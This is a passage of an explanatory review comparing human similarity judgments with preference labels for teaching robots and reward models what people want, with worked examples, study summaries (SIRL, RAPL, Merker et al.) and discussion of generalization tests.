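# Human similarity judgments versus preference labels for learning preferences that generalize

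## Two kinds of question to ask an annotator

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from the answers of human annotators. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal as a formula. For example, hardly anyone could specify in code how carefully a robot should carry a cup, but most people can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Annotators cost money and get tired, so every project has an annotation budget, which is the total number of answers or hours of human time it can use to teach the system.

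Most projects spend their annotation budget on preference labels, where a person says which of two items or behaviors they prefer. Psychologists have long used a different question, the similarity triplet, to map how people perceive things. A person sees three items and says which two are most alike or, equivalently, which is the odd one out. The choice of question matters because a system usually has to act in situations other than the ones it learned from, and the two kinds of answer may not carry over equally well.

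*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of robots that learn from similarity judgments, gives an example that illustrates both questions. A home robot brings a mug of coffee to the table. On some days the owner wants it to carry a favorite mug low, so that a slip won't break it. On other days steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's sensors, so the owner wants plenty of clearance. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, but one with only an espresso shot in it can go right beside the laptop, leaving the rest of the table free. The owner's wishes change from day to day, but they always depend on the mug's height above the table and its distance from the laptop.

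Suppose the robot can take three paths:

| Path | Height above table | Distance from laptop | Trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | 60 cm | 5 s |
| B | 20 cm | 60 cm | 8 s |
| C | 50 cm | 20 cm | 7 s |

When asked which two are most alike, the owner picks A and B because both stay low and well clear of the laptop. The owner prefers A when asked to choose between A and C on a day when the favorite mug is full.

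### From answers to numbers

A representation is the list of numbers a model computes for an item, and the distance between two lists measures how dissimilar the items are. A good representation of the mug's path would include height and distance from the laptop but leave out trip time, which this owner doesn't care about. In units of ten centimeters, path A is then (1, 6), B is (2, 6) and C is (5, 2).

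Similarity triplets train the representation through the triplet loss, a penalty that is high when the model's distances disagree with the person's answer. For an anchor item X, the item P that the person matched with it, and the odd one out N, the penalty is

loss(X, P, N) = max( d(X, P) − d(X, N) + α, 0 )

where d is the squared distance between two representations and α is a margin, the extra gap that the designer demands between near and far. A triplet question has no built-in anchor, so Bobu and colleagues apply the formula twice, with each of the two matched items as the anchor in turn.

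In the good representation, the squared distance is 1 between A and B, 32 between A and C, and 25 between B and C. If α is 1, both penalties are zero, so this triplet does not change the model. If the representation instead holds only trip time, the squared distances are 9 between A and B, 4 between A and C, and 1 between B and C. The penalties are then 9 − 4 + 1 = 6 and 9 − 1 + 1 = 9, a total of 15. Training shrinks this total by pulling A and B together and pushing C away from both. Over many triplets, trip time drops out of the representation because it does not predict the annotators' answers.

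Preference labels usually train a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviors so that preferred ones score higher. The standard link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R is the score, the probability that a person prefers A to C is

P(A over C) = e^R(A) / ( e^R(A) + e^R(C) )

Suppose the owner's score for a path is laptop distance minus height, divided by four. Path A gets 1.25 and path C gets −0.75, a difference of 2, and the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that the owner picks A. Paths A and B differ by only 0.25, which gives 0.56, close to a coin toss. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual answer. That penalty is 0.13 if the owner picks A over C, and 2.13 if the owner picks C. Only differences in score matter, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course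 on reinforcement learning from human feedback, so adding 100 to every path's score changes no prediction. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation rather than a law of nature.

Real labels are messier than the formula. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert describes an eight-point scale without ties that annotators used for early versions of the chatbot Claude, and a public comparison site that lets people declare a tie. Trainers then usually reduce the answers to "chosen" and "rejected". For a chatbot, the single score combines honesty, tone, length, the annotator's own taste and any bias from the screen layout.

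The label "A over C" fits an owner who cares about height, the laptop, or speed, since A is also the quicker path. The triplet answer "A and B" is evidence against speed, because B and C are much closer in trip time, but it fits both an owner who likes low paths and one who dislikes them.

### Why triplets alone never yield a preference

A neighbor with exactly the opposite preferences to the owner's would want the mug high and as near the laptop as possible. Every score would change sign, so path A would get −1.25 and C would get 0.75. The formula would then give a probability of 0.12 for A over C, where the owner's was 0.88. The owner and the neighbor lean opposite ways on any pair of paths, but they describe each path by the same two numbers. They therefore answer every triplet alike, and no procedure that has only their triplet answers can distinguish them.

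More triplets cannot determine the map's location, orientation or scale, because shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the whole map leaves every comparison of distances unchanged. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) shows that, under mild conditions, complete comparisons recover the arrangement up to these transformations as the points grow ever denser. A map on which "low and far from the laptop" points north therefore fits the comparisons as well as one on which it points south. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) treats points that must lie on a sphere, which fixes the center and the size, but comparisons still leave the orientation open.

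The triplets leave more than a sign undetermined. The robot still needs a weight for each number in the representation, and the triplets fit an owner who cares only about height as well as one who cares only about the laptop. The triplets do shrink the problem, from learning a function of raw camera images to learning a couple of weights. Those weights usually come from preference labels, though a demonstration can also supply them. For example, in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) score a robot by how closely the video of its behavior matches the user's ideal behavior in the learned representation.

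The same argument separates representational alignment from behavioral alignment. Representational alignment is how far a model and people agree about which items are alike. Researchers measure it by the share of triplets on which the two agree, or by the correlation between their similarity ratings. Behavioral alignment is how far a model's choices match what people would want or choose. A robot that works for the owner but uses the neighbor's reward has perfect representational alignment, yet it carries the coffee over the keyboard. A model can also behave as people want without representing items as they do. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) compare this to two sorting algorithms that work differently inside but return the same sorted list, in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a review that spans cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. They conclude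 that aligned representations are neither sufficient nor necessary for aligned outputs.

They still think representations matter, because early ones constrain what a system can later learn. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a review of over 100 robotics papers, explains how this goes wrong. The owner's answers depend on the owner's representation, but the robot interprets them through its own. If the robot's list of numbers lacks laptop distance, no choice of weights will reproduce the owner's choices. If the list includes trip time, the robot may mistakenly give it some of the weight. The review's formal measure of alignment therefore rewards a robot representation from which a linear formula can recover the human one, and subtracts a penalty for every extra dimension. A linear formula can flip a sign without a penalty, so this measure also ignores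 the direction of the preferences.

### What a fair comparison looks like

Learning preferences from triplets still requires some preference labels, so a fair experiment compares N triplets plus M labels with N + M labels. If the mug's owner answers 120 questions, for example, they could give 100 triplet answers and 20 labels, or 120 labels. An experiment that compares 100 triplets and 20 labels with 20 labels and an untrained representation shows only that the triplets were better than nothing. The simulations in *SIRL* came close to the fair comparison, using N answers of either kind and then M labels for each new reward, but its study with real people compared triplets only with a random representation. Counting answers also assumes that a triplet and a label take equal time, which may not be true.

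Suppose ten people use the same kind of robot, and height and laptop distance matter to all of them. They can share one set of 100 triplets and add 20 preference labels each, for 300 answers in total. If all 300 answers were preference labels, each person would have 30. The shared triplets therefore have to help more than ten extra labels per person, rather than a hundred for one person. But preference labels can be shared too. The ten people could pool 100 labels to train a common representation and keep 20 each for their own reward. A fair test has to include that option.

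### Three tests of generalization

Preference generalization is how well a learned reward model ranks items unlike those in its training data, or adapts to a new person. Researchers check it in three ways that measure different things.

The easiest check is to test the model on held-out items from the same range. For example, an engineer collects labels on 1,000 pairs of paths, trains on 800 and tests on the other 200. A good result shows that the model has not merely memorized its training pairs. But this check cannot detect a spurious feature, meaning a property that correlates with the preferred answer in the training data but is not what people care about. If the laptop was on the right side of the table in all 1,000 pairs, the paths that kept clear of it swung left, so a reward model that favors swinging left would do well on the 200 test pairs.

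Out-of-distribution items come from a different range of cases than the training data. For example, when the engineer moves the laptop to the left side of the table, the same reward model sends the coffee straight over it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that the two checks can give very different results. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 preference labels, which a program computed from a known true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

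| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, while the true reward used the distance, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored better than feeding the patient. In all three tasks, the learned reward also scored the bad robot above the good one, so the fault was in the reward, not in the search for good behavior. No real annotators took part, and real answers would be noisier. But the failure appeared even with plentiful labels, so adding more of the same kind would not obviously fix it.

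A robot can leave its training range even when the table hasn't been rearranged. It searches for the behavior with the highest score, and that search leads to behavior no annotator saw. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this problem the reward-model generalization gap. The gap is the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on what the optimized system produces.

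Similar gaps appear in language models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) re-tested ten reward models on the response pairs that best distinguished them, drawn from an open pool of prompts, and the resulting ranking differed substantially from the one on conventional benchmarks. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers part of an explanation. It trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on a common set labeled by another reward model. Large score differences between good and bad responses improved accuracy, but accuracy also depended on how well the training comparisons connected to the test cases. By that logic, labels collected with the laptop on the right side of the table do little to help when it is on the left.

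The remaining test is whether a model can learn a new person's preferences from a handful of labels, as the robot must when the owner's sister moves in. A model can pass both earlier tests for the owner and fail completely for her. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that high held-out accuracy can coexist with systematic failure for a minority of raters. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could rank responses to suit users with different preferences, and the best one picked the right response from a set of candidates only 49.27% of the time. But their prompts convey the preference in words, so the test doesn't show how quickly a model would learn the sister's preferences from her labels.

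A method can improve on one of these tests and not on another. Triplets might give the robot a representation that works for the sister as well as the owner, but the robot could still fail when the laptop moves. If the laptop was also on the right for every path in the triplets, "swings left" and "keeps clear of the laptop" would still be correlated, and similarity judgments could not separate them.

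### Three ways to spend the budget

The similarity-first position is to spend most of the budget on triplets, so that the representation captures what people care about, and then learn each person's reward from a few labels. The preferences-throughout position is to ask only about what people want, since that is what the system must get right. The combined position is to mix the two kinds of question, or to ask a richer question that yields both kinds of answer.

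Using only preference labels does not require training a reward model on them directly. *What Matters to You?* (2023), the earlier version of the work by Tian and colleagues, reports that learning a reward straight from images took more preference labels than an end user could be expected to give. Both versions instead use all the preference labels to train the representation. Annotators rank three videos by preference, and training treats the second-best video as more similar to the best than the worst one is. These triplets differ from ordinary similarity triplets because the annotator has already said which videos are better. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) trains representations from pairwise preferences and from such ranked triplets, with the same form of reward, so it compares two kinds of preference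 data and does not test plain similarity judgments. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) describes a way to combine the two kinds of question with a small change to the usual one. The person may answer that two situations are equivalent, and training weights those answers separately.

Which of these positions is right depends on a few facts. One is how quickly and consistently people answer each kind of question. If a triplet takes three times as long as a label, or people answer it less consistently, the similarity-first plan starts at a large disadvantage. Another is how many people and tasks can share a representation. For one owner with one fixed wish, there is little reason to learn features that only somebody else would use.

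It is harder to tell whether similarity judgments track what people value. Take path A, which is low and far from the laptop, and add path D, which is high and far, and path E, which is low and near. In the two-number representation, D and E are equally distant from A. An owner who dreads spills will probably pair A with D, and one who dreads breakage will probably pair it with E. If people answer like that, triplets give some information about how much each feature matters, though still not about whether people want more or less of it. But an owner might also pair two paths because they trace the same graceful curve, and then part of the annotation budget is spent on learning a feature that nobody wants the robot to act on.

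Even a faithful copy of the human representation helps only if it leads to better choices outside the training range. The definitions do not guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment. The last dispute is over what the robot starts with. A model already trained on millions of images or documents may represent height and laptop distance well enough without any annotation. In that case the hundred triplets would add very little, and the owner would do better to give a hundred more preference labels.

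## The case for similarity judgments

The argument for spending most of the budget on triplets comes from Bobu and colleagues, who called their method similarity-based implicit representation learning, or SIRL. It has four steps:

1. What people want changes with the person, the task and the day, but the features behind their wishes stay the same.
2. Preference labels reveal only the features that a person is weighing at the time.
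3. Similarity answers reveal every feature that a person notices, whether or not it matters to them today.
4. A robot should therefore learn the features from similarity answers first, and then learn each new reward from a few preference labels.

If this is right, the robot has to learn the features only once, and everyone who uses it later can start from there.

### Whether people share the features

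*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023), a dissertation that includes the SIRL work, explains why a designer can't simply write down the features. Almost anyone would think of efficient movement and the tilt of the cup, but few would think of one user's expensive laptop, and no data set of past behavior covers every person, home and task. The review of robot representations by Bobu and colleagues argues that teaching the representation first should take less human effort overall, because it is smaller than the raw sensor data and many tasks can share it, but the review doesn't test this prediction.

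People can use the same feature and still disagree about how it works. Bobu notes that the meaning of "close" varies with the person and the context. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, twelve people taught a robot context-dependent features. For distance from a person, six wanted roughly the same thing and the other six described five variations. For distance from a stove, seven roughly agreed and the other five had their own variants.

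A shared representation could still work for all twelve, but it would have to include whatever changes the feature's importance, perhaps whether the stove is hot. The robot would then have to learn from each person's labels how to combine the two, which is harder than learning a single weight.

### What an indifferent owner's labels hide

Suppose the mug's owner has a spill-proof laptop and cares only about keeping the mug low. Path A, as before, is 10 cm above the table and 60 cm from the laptop. Path D, the high path, is 50 cm above the table and also 60 cm from the laptop. Path E, the near path, is 10 cm above the table but only 20 cm from the laptop. If the owner's score for a path is minus its height in tens of centimeters, A and E both get −1 and D gets −5. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 0.98 chance that the owner picks A over D, and exactly a 0.5 chance that they pick A over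 E.

A representation that holds only height gives the same probabilities, so training on this owner's labels never penalizes the robot for discarding information about the laptop. This becomes a problem when the owner's sister moves in with an ordinary laptop and prefers A to E. A height-only representation maps both paths to the same number, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels she gives. The robot would have to retrain the representation on her labels, which is the demanding step that sharing should avoid.

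The owner next sees paths A, E and B, where B is 20 cm high and 60 cm from the laptop. If the owner pairs A with B because both stay well clear of the laptop, the triplet loss with a margin of 1 is 3 for the height-only representation and zero for one with both height and laptop distance. Training therefore favors keeping laptop distance, even though this owner's preferences don't depend on it.

All of this depends on the owner pairing A with B. An owner who ignores the laptop would pair A with E, because their heights match exactly, and the triplet would reveal no more about the laptop than the labels did. Bobu and colleagues expect people to notice the laptop because they assume that two behaviors look different to a person if even one relevant feature differs. They think someone judging similarity draws on a general picture of the world that covers all the tasks that person has in mind,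 though the judgments may shift with context.

Preference labels could also reveal the laptop feature if they came from enough people, since some of those people would own ordinary laptops. The objection is that somebody has to choose a group whose wishes cover those of future users. Bobu and colleagues write in their review that designers then trade handcrafting features for "hand-crafting task distributions". But they make much the same complaint about proxy tasks, which are exercises that people do only to teach the representation. Similarity questions are proxy tasks, and somebody still has to choose which paths to show.

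The other alternatives have drawbacks too. People could teach the robot one feature at a time, but they can't always break down what they care about into separate concepts. Contrastive learning needs no annotators, because a designer typically makes altered copies of an image and trains the model to treat them as alike. The model then learns the designer's view of what is irrelevant, which may differ from the user's.

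### Features that always move together

Triplets can't separate two features that always vary together, as with the laptop that was always on the right. Suppose instead that the robot always lifts the mug as it nears the laptop, to clear the screen. It shows the owner path A, path C (50 cm high, 20 cm from the laptop) and a path F (20 cm high, 50 cm from the laptop). In all three, height and laptop distance add up to 70 cm. These are the squared distances in units of ten centimeters, for three different representations:

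| Pair | Height and laptop distance | Height only | Height minus laptop distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and F | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| F and C | 18 | 9 | 36 |
| A and C | 32 | 16 | 64 |

The columns differ only in scale, so all three representations pair A with F. They would also agree on any other triplet of paths that add up to 70 cm, so more questions of this kind wouldn't help distinguish them.

If the robot has learned only height minus laptop distance, it gives −1 to two new paths, the high path D and the near path E. It scores them equally, so it can't represent the preference of an owner who wants E because they're worried about breakage, or of one who wants D because they're worried about spills.

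Preference labels on the same paths would be no better. The remedy is to show people paths like D and E, in which the features don't vary together. To get variety, Bobu and colleagues chose 10,000 random pairs of start and end points for their simulated arm and randomly bent the shortest path between each pair. The resulting variety doesn't guarantee that every pair of features varies independently.

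### SIRL in simulation

SIRL's network takes a whole path as a list of numbers, such as positions and angles, and returns a representation of six numbers. Bobu and colleagues train this network on triplets and then freeze it, so that later training can't change it. A second network then learns from preference labels to turn the six numbers into a score. They tested the method in two simulated environments.

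| | GridRobot | JacoRobot |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 5-by-5 grid with two obstacles and a laptop | Robot arm with seven joints, at a table with a laptop and a person |
| Steps in a path | 9 | 21 |
| Input numbers per path | 19 | 2,037 |
| Features that matter | Distance to each of the three objects; final angle of the cup | Height above the table; how upright the cup is; horizontal distance from the laptop; distance from the person, with extra weight in front of them |

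A program answered the questions in place of people. For each triplet, it computed the four features of every path and paired the two paths whose features were closest. For each preference question, it picked the path with the higher true reward, and every true reward was a weighted sum of the same four features. The simulations therefore assume that people share features and notice all of them. They can test whether a network can extract the features from a realistic number of such answers, and whether that makes new rewards easier to learn.

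SIRL had four competitors:

- VAE, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each path into a few numbers and reconstruct it, without any human answers.
- MultiPref learns from the preference labels of either 10 or 50 simulated people, each with a different reward. Their reward models share the early layers of the network.
- SinglePref learns from the labels of one imaginary person who weighs all the features equally.
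- Random is a network with random starting weights and no pretraining.

SIRL received N triplets, while MultiPref and SinglePref each received N preference labels, with N ranging from 100 to 1,000. MultiPref's labels came from 50 people, who each supplied 20 when N was 1,000 and two when N was 100. Some versions of SIRL also started from a trained VAE.

All the competing methods did better when later training could still change the representation, so Bobu and colleagues compared frozen SIRL with unfrozen versions of them. An unfrozen random network is a stronger baseline than its name suggests, because it amounts to ordinary reward learning from the new person's labels alone.

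Feature prediction error measures whether the representation contains the right information. A linear formula is fitted to predict the four true features from the representation, and the error is its average squared mistake on held-out paths. Test preference accuracy measures whether the representation is useful for learning new preferences. A reward model was trained for each of 20 newly drawn rewards, using between 10 and 190 preference labels, and the accuracy is how often it picked the preferred path in held-out pairs. These pairs came from the same collection of paths as the training pairs, so the test shows how well a robot adapts to new preferences but not how well it handles out-of-distribution paths.

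### What the simulations found

With enough triplets, SIRL had a lower feature prediction error than every competitor in both environments. Among the preference methods in GridRobot, labels from 10 people gave better features than labels from one person or from 50, and the 50-person version did worse than random weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that one person's labels lead the network to overfit to a single reward, while 50 people with a few labels each teach it too little about any of their rewards. A designer who pretrains on preferences therefore has to guess how many people to spread the labels across. Triplets avoid this problem because the simulated answers don't depend on anyone's reward.

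In GridRobot, accuracy on new rewards was about the same with 100 triplets as with 1,000. JacoRobot was much harder. With 100 triplets, plain SIRL performed at random. It had to find four features among 2,037 numbers, and later preference labels couldn't correct its representation, which stayed frozen. The version that started from a VAE did only as well as the VAE alone. The methods pretrained on 100 preference labels did only about as well as the random network.

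SIRL did better against its competitors with more triplets, and at 1,000 both versions beat all of them in both environments. Starting from a VAE helped in GridRobot but hurt in JacoRobot, where the VAE was poor at compressing so many related numbers into a useful form.

In their review, Bobu and colleagues replotted the JacoRobot results using their own measure of alignment. Representations trained on enough triplets matched the true features better than the raw data did, while those trained on too few learned the wrong structure and matched poorly. A JacoRobot owner who answers only 100 triplets therefore gains nothing, so the similarity-first plan needs either a very patient owner or several people who pool their answers.

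Most surprisingly, the random network often beat the networks pretrained on preference labels, so hundreds of labels about other rewards could leave the robot worse prepared for a new reward than no labels at all. Bobu and colleagues think the pretrained networks picked up spurious features, which the new person's labels then had to undo.

This supports their claim that preference labels are a poor way to teach features. But the result may also reflect a weak method of pretraining on preferences. Labels from 10 people with different rewards carry information about all the features those people weigh, and a better method might extract more of it. The simulations also never use a large number of labels to learn a single reward. An owner with one lasting wish could give 1,000 labels about it, but the reward models in the test had at most 190.

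### The user study

Bobu and colleagues then recruited 10 people aged 20 to 28 from their campus, most with a technical background. They used the JacoRobot arm but removed the simulated person from the scene, which left height above the table and distance from the laptop as the two features. They explained both features to the participants and gave examples of possible preferences. Each participant then answered 100 triplets, replaying the three paths in each one on a screen.

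Each participant received a preference only afterwards, in the form of a scenario. In one scenario, the kitchen is smoky and the mug is empty, so the robot should stay high above the table and close to the laptop. Each participant answered 100 preference questions in line with their scenario. The researchers used all 1,000 triplets to learn one shared representation. They trained a reward model for each participant on 70 of that participant's labels, tested it on the other 30, and averaged the accuracy over 50 different splits.

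SIRL's representation was twice as predictive of the two true features as a random one (p < 0.0001). It also led to higher preference accuracy in three tests. The F statistic in the table measures the gap between the two methods relative to the spread within each, and the last column converts it into the share of total variation that the choice of method explains.

| Test | F(1, 18) | p | Share of variation |
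|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own labels, triplets from all ten | 6.02 | 0.025 | 25% |
| Participants' own labels, triplets from the other nine | 4.75 | 0.043 | 21% |
| Simulated labels, triplets from all ten | 16.11 | < 0.001 | 47% |

The middle row matters most for the similarity-first plan. People did almost as well with triplets contributed entirely by others as with a set that included their own. A household or manufacturer can collect triplets once and reuse them for everybody only if this holds.

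The evidence is thin, though. The ten accuracies in the first row are all based on the same 1,000 triplets, so they aren't ten independent trials. In the middle row, any two participants' representations draw on the same eight people's answers. The ten participants also came from one campus and had just heard the same explanation of the same two features, which made them unusually likely to agree about what is similar.

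The study's main weakness is that its only baseline was the random representation. Bobu and colleagues reasonably chose it because it was the best realistic competitor in the simulations, but the two methods did not receive equal amounts of human data. SIRL used 1,000 triplets from the group plus 70 labels from each person, while the random representation used only the 70 labels. Nobody gave 100 extra preference labels in place of the triplets.

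Explaining the features also removed much of the problem that triplets are supposed to solve. Triplets are meant for cases in which nobody can list what matters, but if a designer can name the two features, an engineer can write code to compute them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" the participants' representations, and they call for a study of people who already live with a robot and have their own wishes.

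Some participants also struggled to trade off the two features. With paths A, D and E, for example, the answer may depend on whether a person worries more about spills or breakage. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that similarity answers might not be entirely independent of preferences.

Some participants also judged the same paths differently depending on the angle from which they viewed them on screen. The researchers think the interface partly explains why the effect was much smaller than in simulation. Some triplets took people longer than others, and the researchers suggest that a robot could give slow answers less weight.

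The representation may even have mixed up the two features. SIRL did slightly better for the six participants whose scenarios involved both height and the laptop, as it would if the representation held only height minus laptop distance. Such a representation would suit someone who wants the mug high and near the laptop, but it would work poorly for someone who cares only about height. With so few participants, the difference could also be chance.

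To make the trade-offs easier, Bobu and colleagues propose building the representation in stages. The robot would use its current estimate of the features to choose triplets that focus on one feature at a time. They have not tested this with people.

### Follow-up studies

Researchers have since applied SIRL's loss to other kinds of data and its similarity questions to other problems, but none of the follow-ups described here compares similarity answers with an equal number of preference labels from real people. Tian and colleagues point out that methods like SIRL have worked with handmade features or short lists of positions, whereas many robots have to learn from camera images.

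In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) object that similarity questions are a chore, because answering them does nothing for a user who just wants to customize a robot. They also criticize SIRL's experimenters for telling participants what to prefer. Their own method gets its triplets from users' browsing. They asked 25 people to choose the videos, sounds and head movements that Kuri, a small home robot, would use while helping them find items in a room. Participants scrolled through up to 100 options at a time and tried out the ones that looked interesting.

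The method builds each triplet from two options that a person tried and one that they ignored, or from one they tried and two they ignored, and applies the same loss as SIRL. The data was quick to collect. Each participant tried about 73 options, spending an average of nine seconds on each, while picking a favorite from three options took 27 seconds.

A new group of 42 people then ranked signals, and Dennler and colleagues tested how well different representations predicted the rankings. For videos and sounds, their method combined with an autoencoder predicted best. For head movements, a random network tied for best. They also trained simple linear reward models on representations of five sizes for each of the three kinds of signal. Representations that used browsing data did best in 13 of the 15 cases, but only one of those used browsing data alone, and the other 12 combined it with an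 autoencoder.

The study supports the idea that features learned from one group can help in learning another group's preferences, and its participants formed their own preferences. It provides less evidence about similarity judgments because people tried the options that appealed to them, so the triplets reflect what people liked as well as which options are similar.

Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, used SIRL for a robot that offers a substitute when it can't safely fetch the requested object. They tested it on 10 kitchen objects and three purposes: sorting by color, microwaving soup and serving wine at a formal dinner. For each purpose, they took five of the objects in turn and had each method pick the most similar of the other nine. SIRL was right in 12 of the 15 cases. BERT, an older language model that compares text descriptions, and GPT-4o,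 a 2024 chatbot model, were each right in nine.

The conditions of that test helped SIRL considerably. A simulated person answered the triplet questions, and the network started from 20 handmade features such as color and material. SIRL also learned a separate notion of similarity for each purpose, so the answers depended on the task, whereas the original argument requires them to be independent of it.

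Jeong and colleagues also asked 20 people from two university laboratories which substitutes they would accept. With either SIRL or GPT-4o, the robot's behavior matched their answers about 70% to 100% of the time, including cases in which it could safely fetch the original object. SIRL's advantage over GPT-4o largely disappeared in this test, and GPT-4o needed no triplets.

The most direct challenge comes from Bobu's own laboratory. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the problem of the neglected laptop with preference questions alone. The robot starts with a list of candidate features and a few demonstrations. It works out which features the person handled consistently and which they neglected, and a language model helps it identify irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple. The robot keeps the weights of the consistently handled features, treats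 those of the neglected features as unknown and assumes those of the irrelevant features are near zero. It then picks pairs of paths that differ mainly in the neglected features, and it can also tell the person which features to watch.

In simulation, this starting point improved the learned reward by 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. Merker and colleagues then tested 12 people, who answered ten questions on each of two coffee-carrying tasks. The initial teaching had neglected the laptop in one task and the distance to a person in the other. The targeted starting point and the explanations each improved the result (both p < 0.001), and each helped more when combined with the other.

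Participants also found the questions easier when the robot named a feature to focus on, which suggests that SIRL's idea of focusing on one feature at a time could help with triplets too. But one participant preferred to decide how to balance the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named one.

In the user study, the researchers told the robot which features were well taught, which were neglected and which were irrelevant. A robot that has to work this out for itself would probably do somewhat worse. Still, ten well-chosen preference questions are far fewer than the hundreds of triplets that SIRL needed, and they also teach the robot the direction of the preference.

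The method of Merker and colleagues can learn a weight for laptop distance only if that feature is on the list of candidates. A triplet can in principle reveal the feature even if no one has named it, provided that people notice the laptop and that its distance varies independently of the other features across the paths.

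## The case for preference labels

The preferences-throughout position is that preference labels can also teach the features, even to a robot that starts with no list of them and sees only camera images. This is a stronger claim than Merker and colleagues made.

The main argument for preference labels is that they measure what the robot has to predict. A few labels are enough to determine whether the mug's owner wants the mug high or low, which similarity triplets alone cannot do. The remaining labels can be used to learn how much each feature matters.

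Preference labels also leave out differences that nobody values. Suppose the owner has a red mug and a blue one. In a triplet, they may pair two paths because the mug is red in both. Training then keeps color in the representation, and the reward model can learn to reward a color the owner doesn't prefer. More triplets would not correct this, because they would only confirm that the owner notices color. With only a few preference labels, the red mug might also happen to appear on the better paths, but that pattern would disappear with more labels.

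Finally, preference labels can shape the representation as well as the score. In a typical reward model, the early layers compute a representation and the last layer turns it into a score, and training can adjust all of them. If the owner keeps rejecting paths near the laptop, the early layers have to extract laptop distance from the image, because the last layer can't predict the owner's answers without it.

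As with the spill-proof laptop, such a representation may be useless to the owner's sister. This matters less if the robot can learn her preferences from scratch with a few labels, so much of the dispute depends on how many labels a robot needs when it starts from images. Ordinary reward learning needs many, and Tian and colleagues found that collecting 200 rankings of robot videos for a single task took about a day.

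### How RAPL learns from rankings

*What Matters to You?* introduced a method that needs fewer answers, called representation-aligned preference-based learning, or RAPL. It has five steps:

1. An annotator ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst.
2. An encoder, which is a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, turns each video frame into 32 numbers.
3. The distance between two videos is the cost of matching the frames of one to the frames of the other.
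4. Training adjusts the encoder so that the second-best video is closer to the best one than the worst video is.
5. The robot then earns a higher reward the more closely its own frames match a video of ideal behavior.

The matching in step 3 uses optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to move goods from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Suppose the encoder has learned only the mug's height. The ideal video has three frames, with the mug at 10, 20 and 30 cm, and the robot's video has it at 12, 20 and 34 cm. The plan with the smallest total height difference matches 12 with 10, 20 with 20 and 34 with 30, which gives differences of 2, 0 and 4. Each frame counts for a third of its video, so the distance between the videos is 2. The reward for each frame is minus its share of that distance, so the robot earns −0.67 for the first frame, 0 for the second and −1.33 for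 the third.

This kind of matching ignores the order of the frames. A video of the mug being lowered from 30 cm to 10 cm would match the ideal video perfectly, even though the ideal video shows it being lifted. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* that optimal transport methods often have trouble keeping the steps of a long task in order, and that the robot may abandon its goal.

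For step 4, RAPL uses the Bradley-Terry formula with minus the distance in place of the score. If the owner ranks A best, B second and C worst, the formula gives the probability that B is the closer match to A:

P(B closer than C) = e^−d(A, B) / ( e^−d(A, B) + e^−d(A, C) )

Training adjusts the encoder to raise this probability. If each of the three paths from the first example is treated as a single frame and d is the squared distance, a representation that holds only trip time gives distances of 9 and 4 and a probability of 0.007. A representation that holds height and laptop distance gives distances of 1 and 32 and a probability of almost 1. Training on the ranking therefore removes trip time from the representation, just as training on the similarity triplet did.

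But rankings and similarity answers don't always agree. Suppose path G is 50 cm high and 90 cm from the laptop, and path H is 30 cm high and 60 cm from it. The owner's score is a quarter of the difference between laptop distance and height, measured in tens of centimetres. It is 1.25 for A, 1 for G and 0.75 for H, so the ranking is A, G, H. Yet A looks much more like H, at a squared distance of 4, than like G, at 25. RAPL has to reproduce the answer implied by the ranking, that A is closer to G than to H. A representation with both features gives that answer a probability of almost zero, while one that holds only laptop distance minus height gives it 0.95.

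Rankings therefore push the encoder toward a single number, the owner's score. That is ideal for this owner, but the sister may weigh height and laptop distance differently, and she can't recover the two features from their difference. RAPL's stated aim is to align the robot's representation with the human's. But the rankings capture how similarly one person values the videos, which is narrower than how alike the videos look.

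### Results in simulation

The experiments compared RAPL with direct reward prediction, the ordinary method of training a network to turn an image into a score. Both methods learned from the same 150 rankings, started from the same pretrained encoder, and adjusted only its last layer. The robots then practiced by trial and error to maximize the learned reward. To make sure any difference came from the reward, the experimenters gave every robot the objects' exact positions and used the camera images only to compute the reward.

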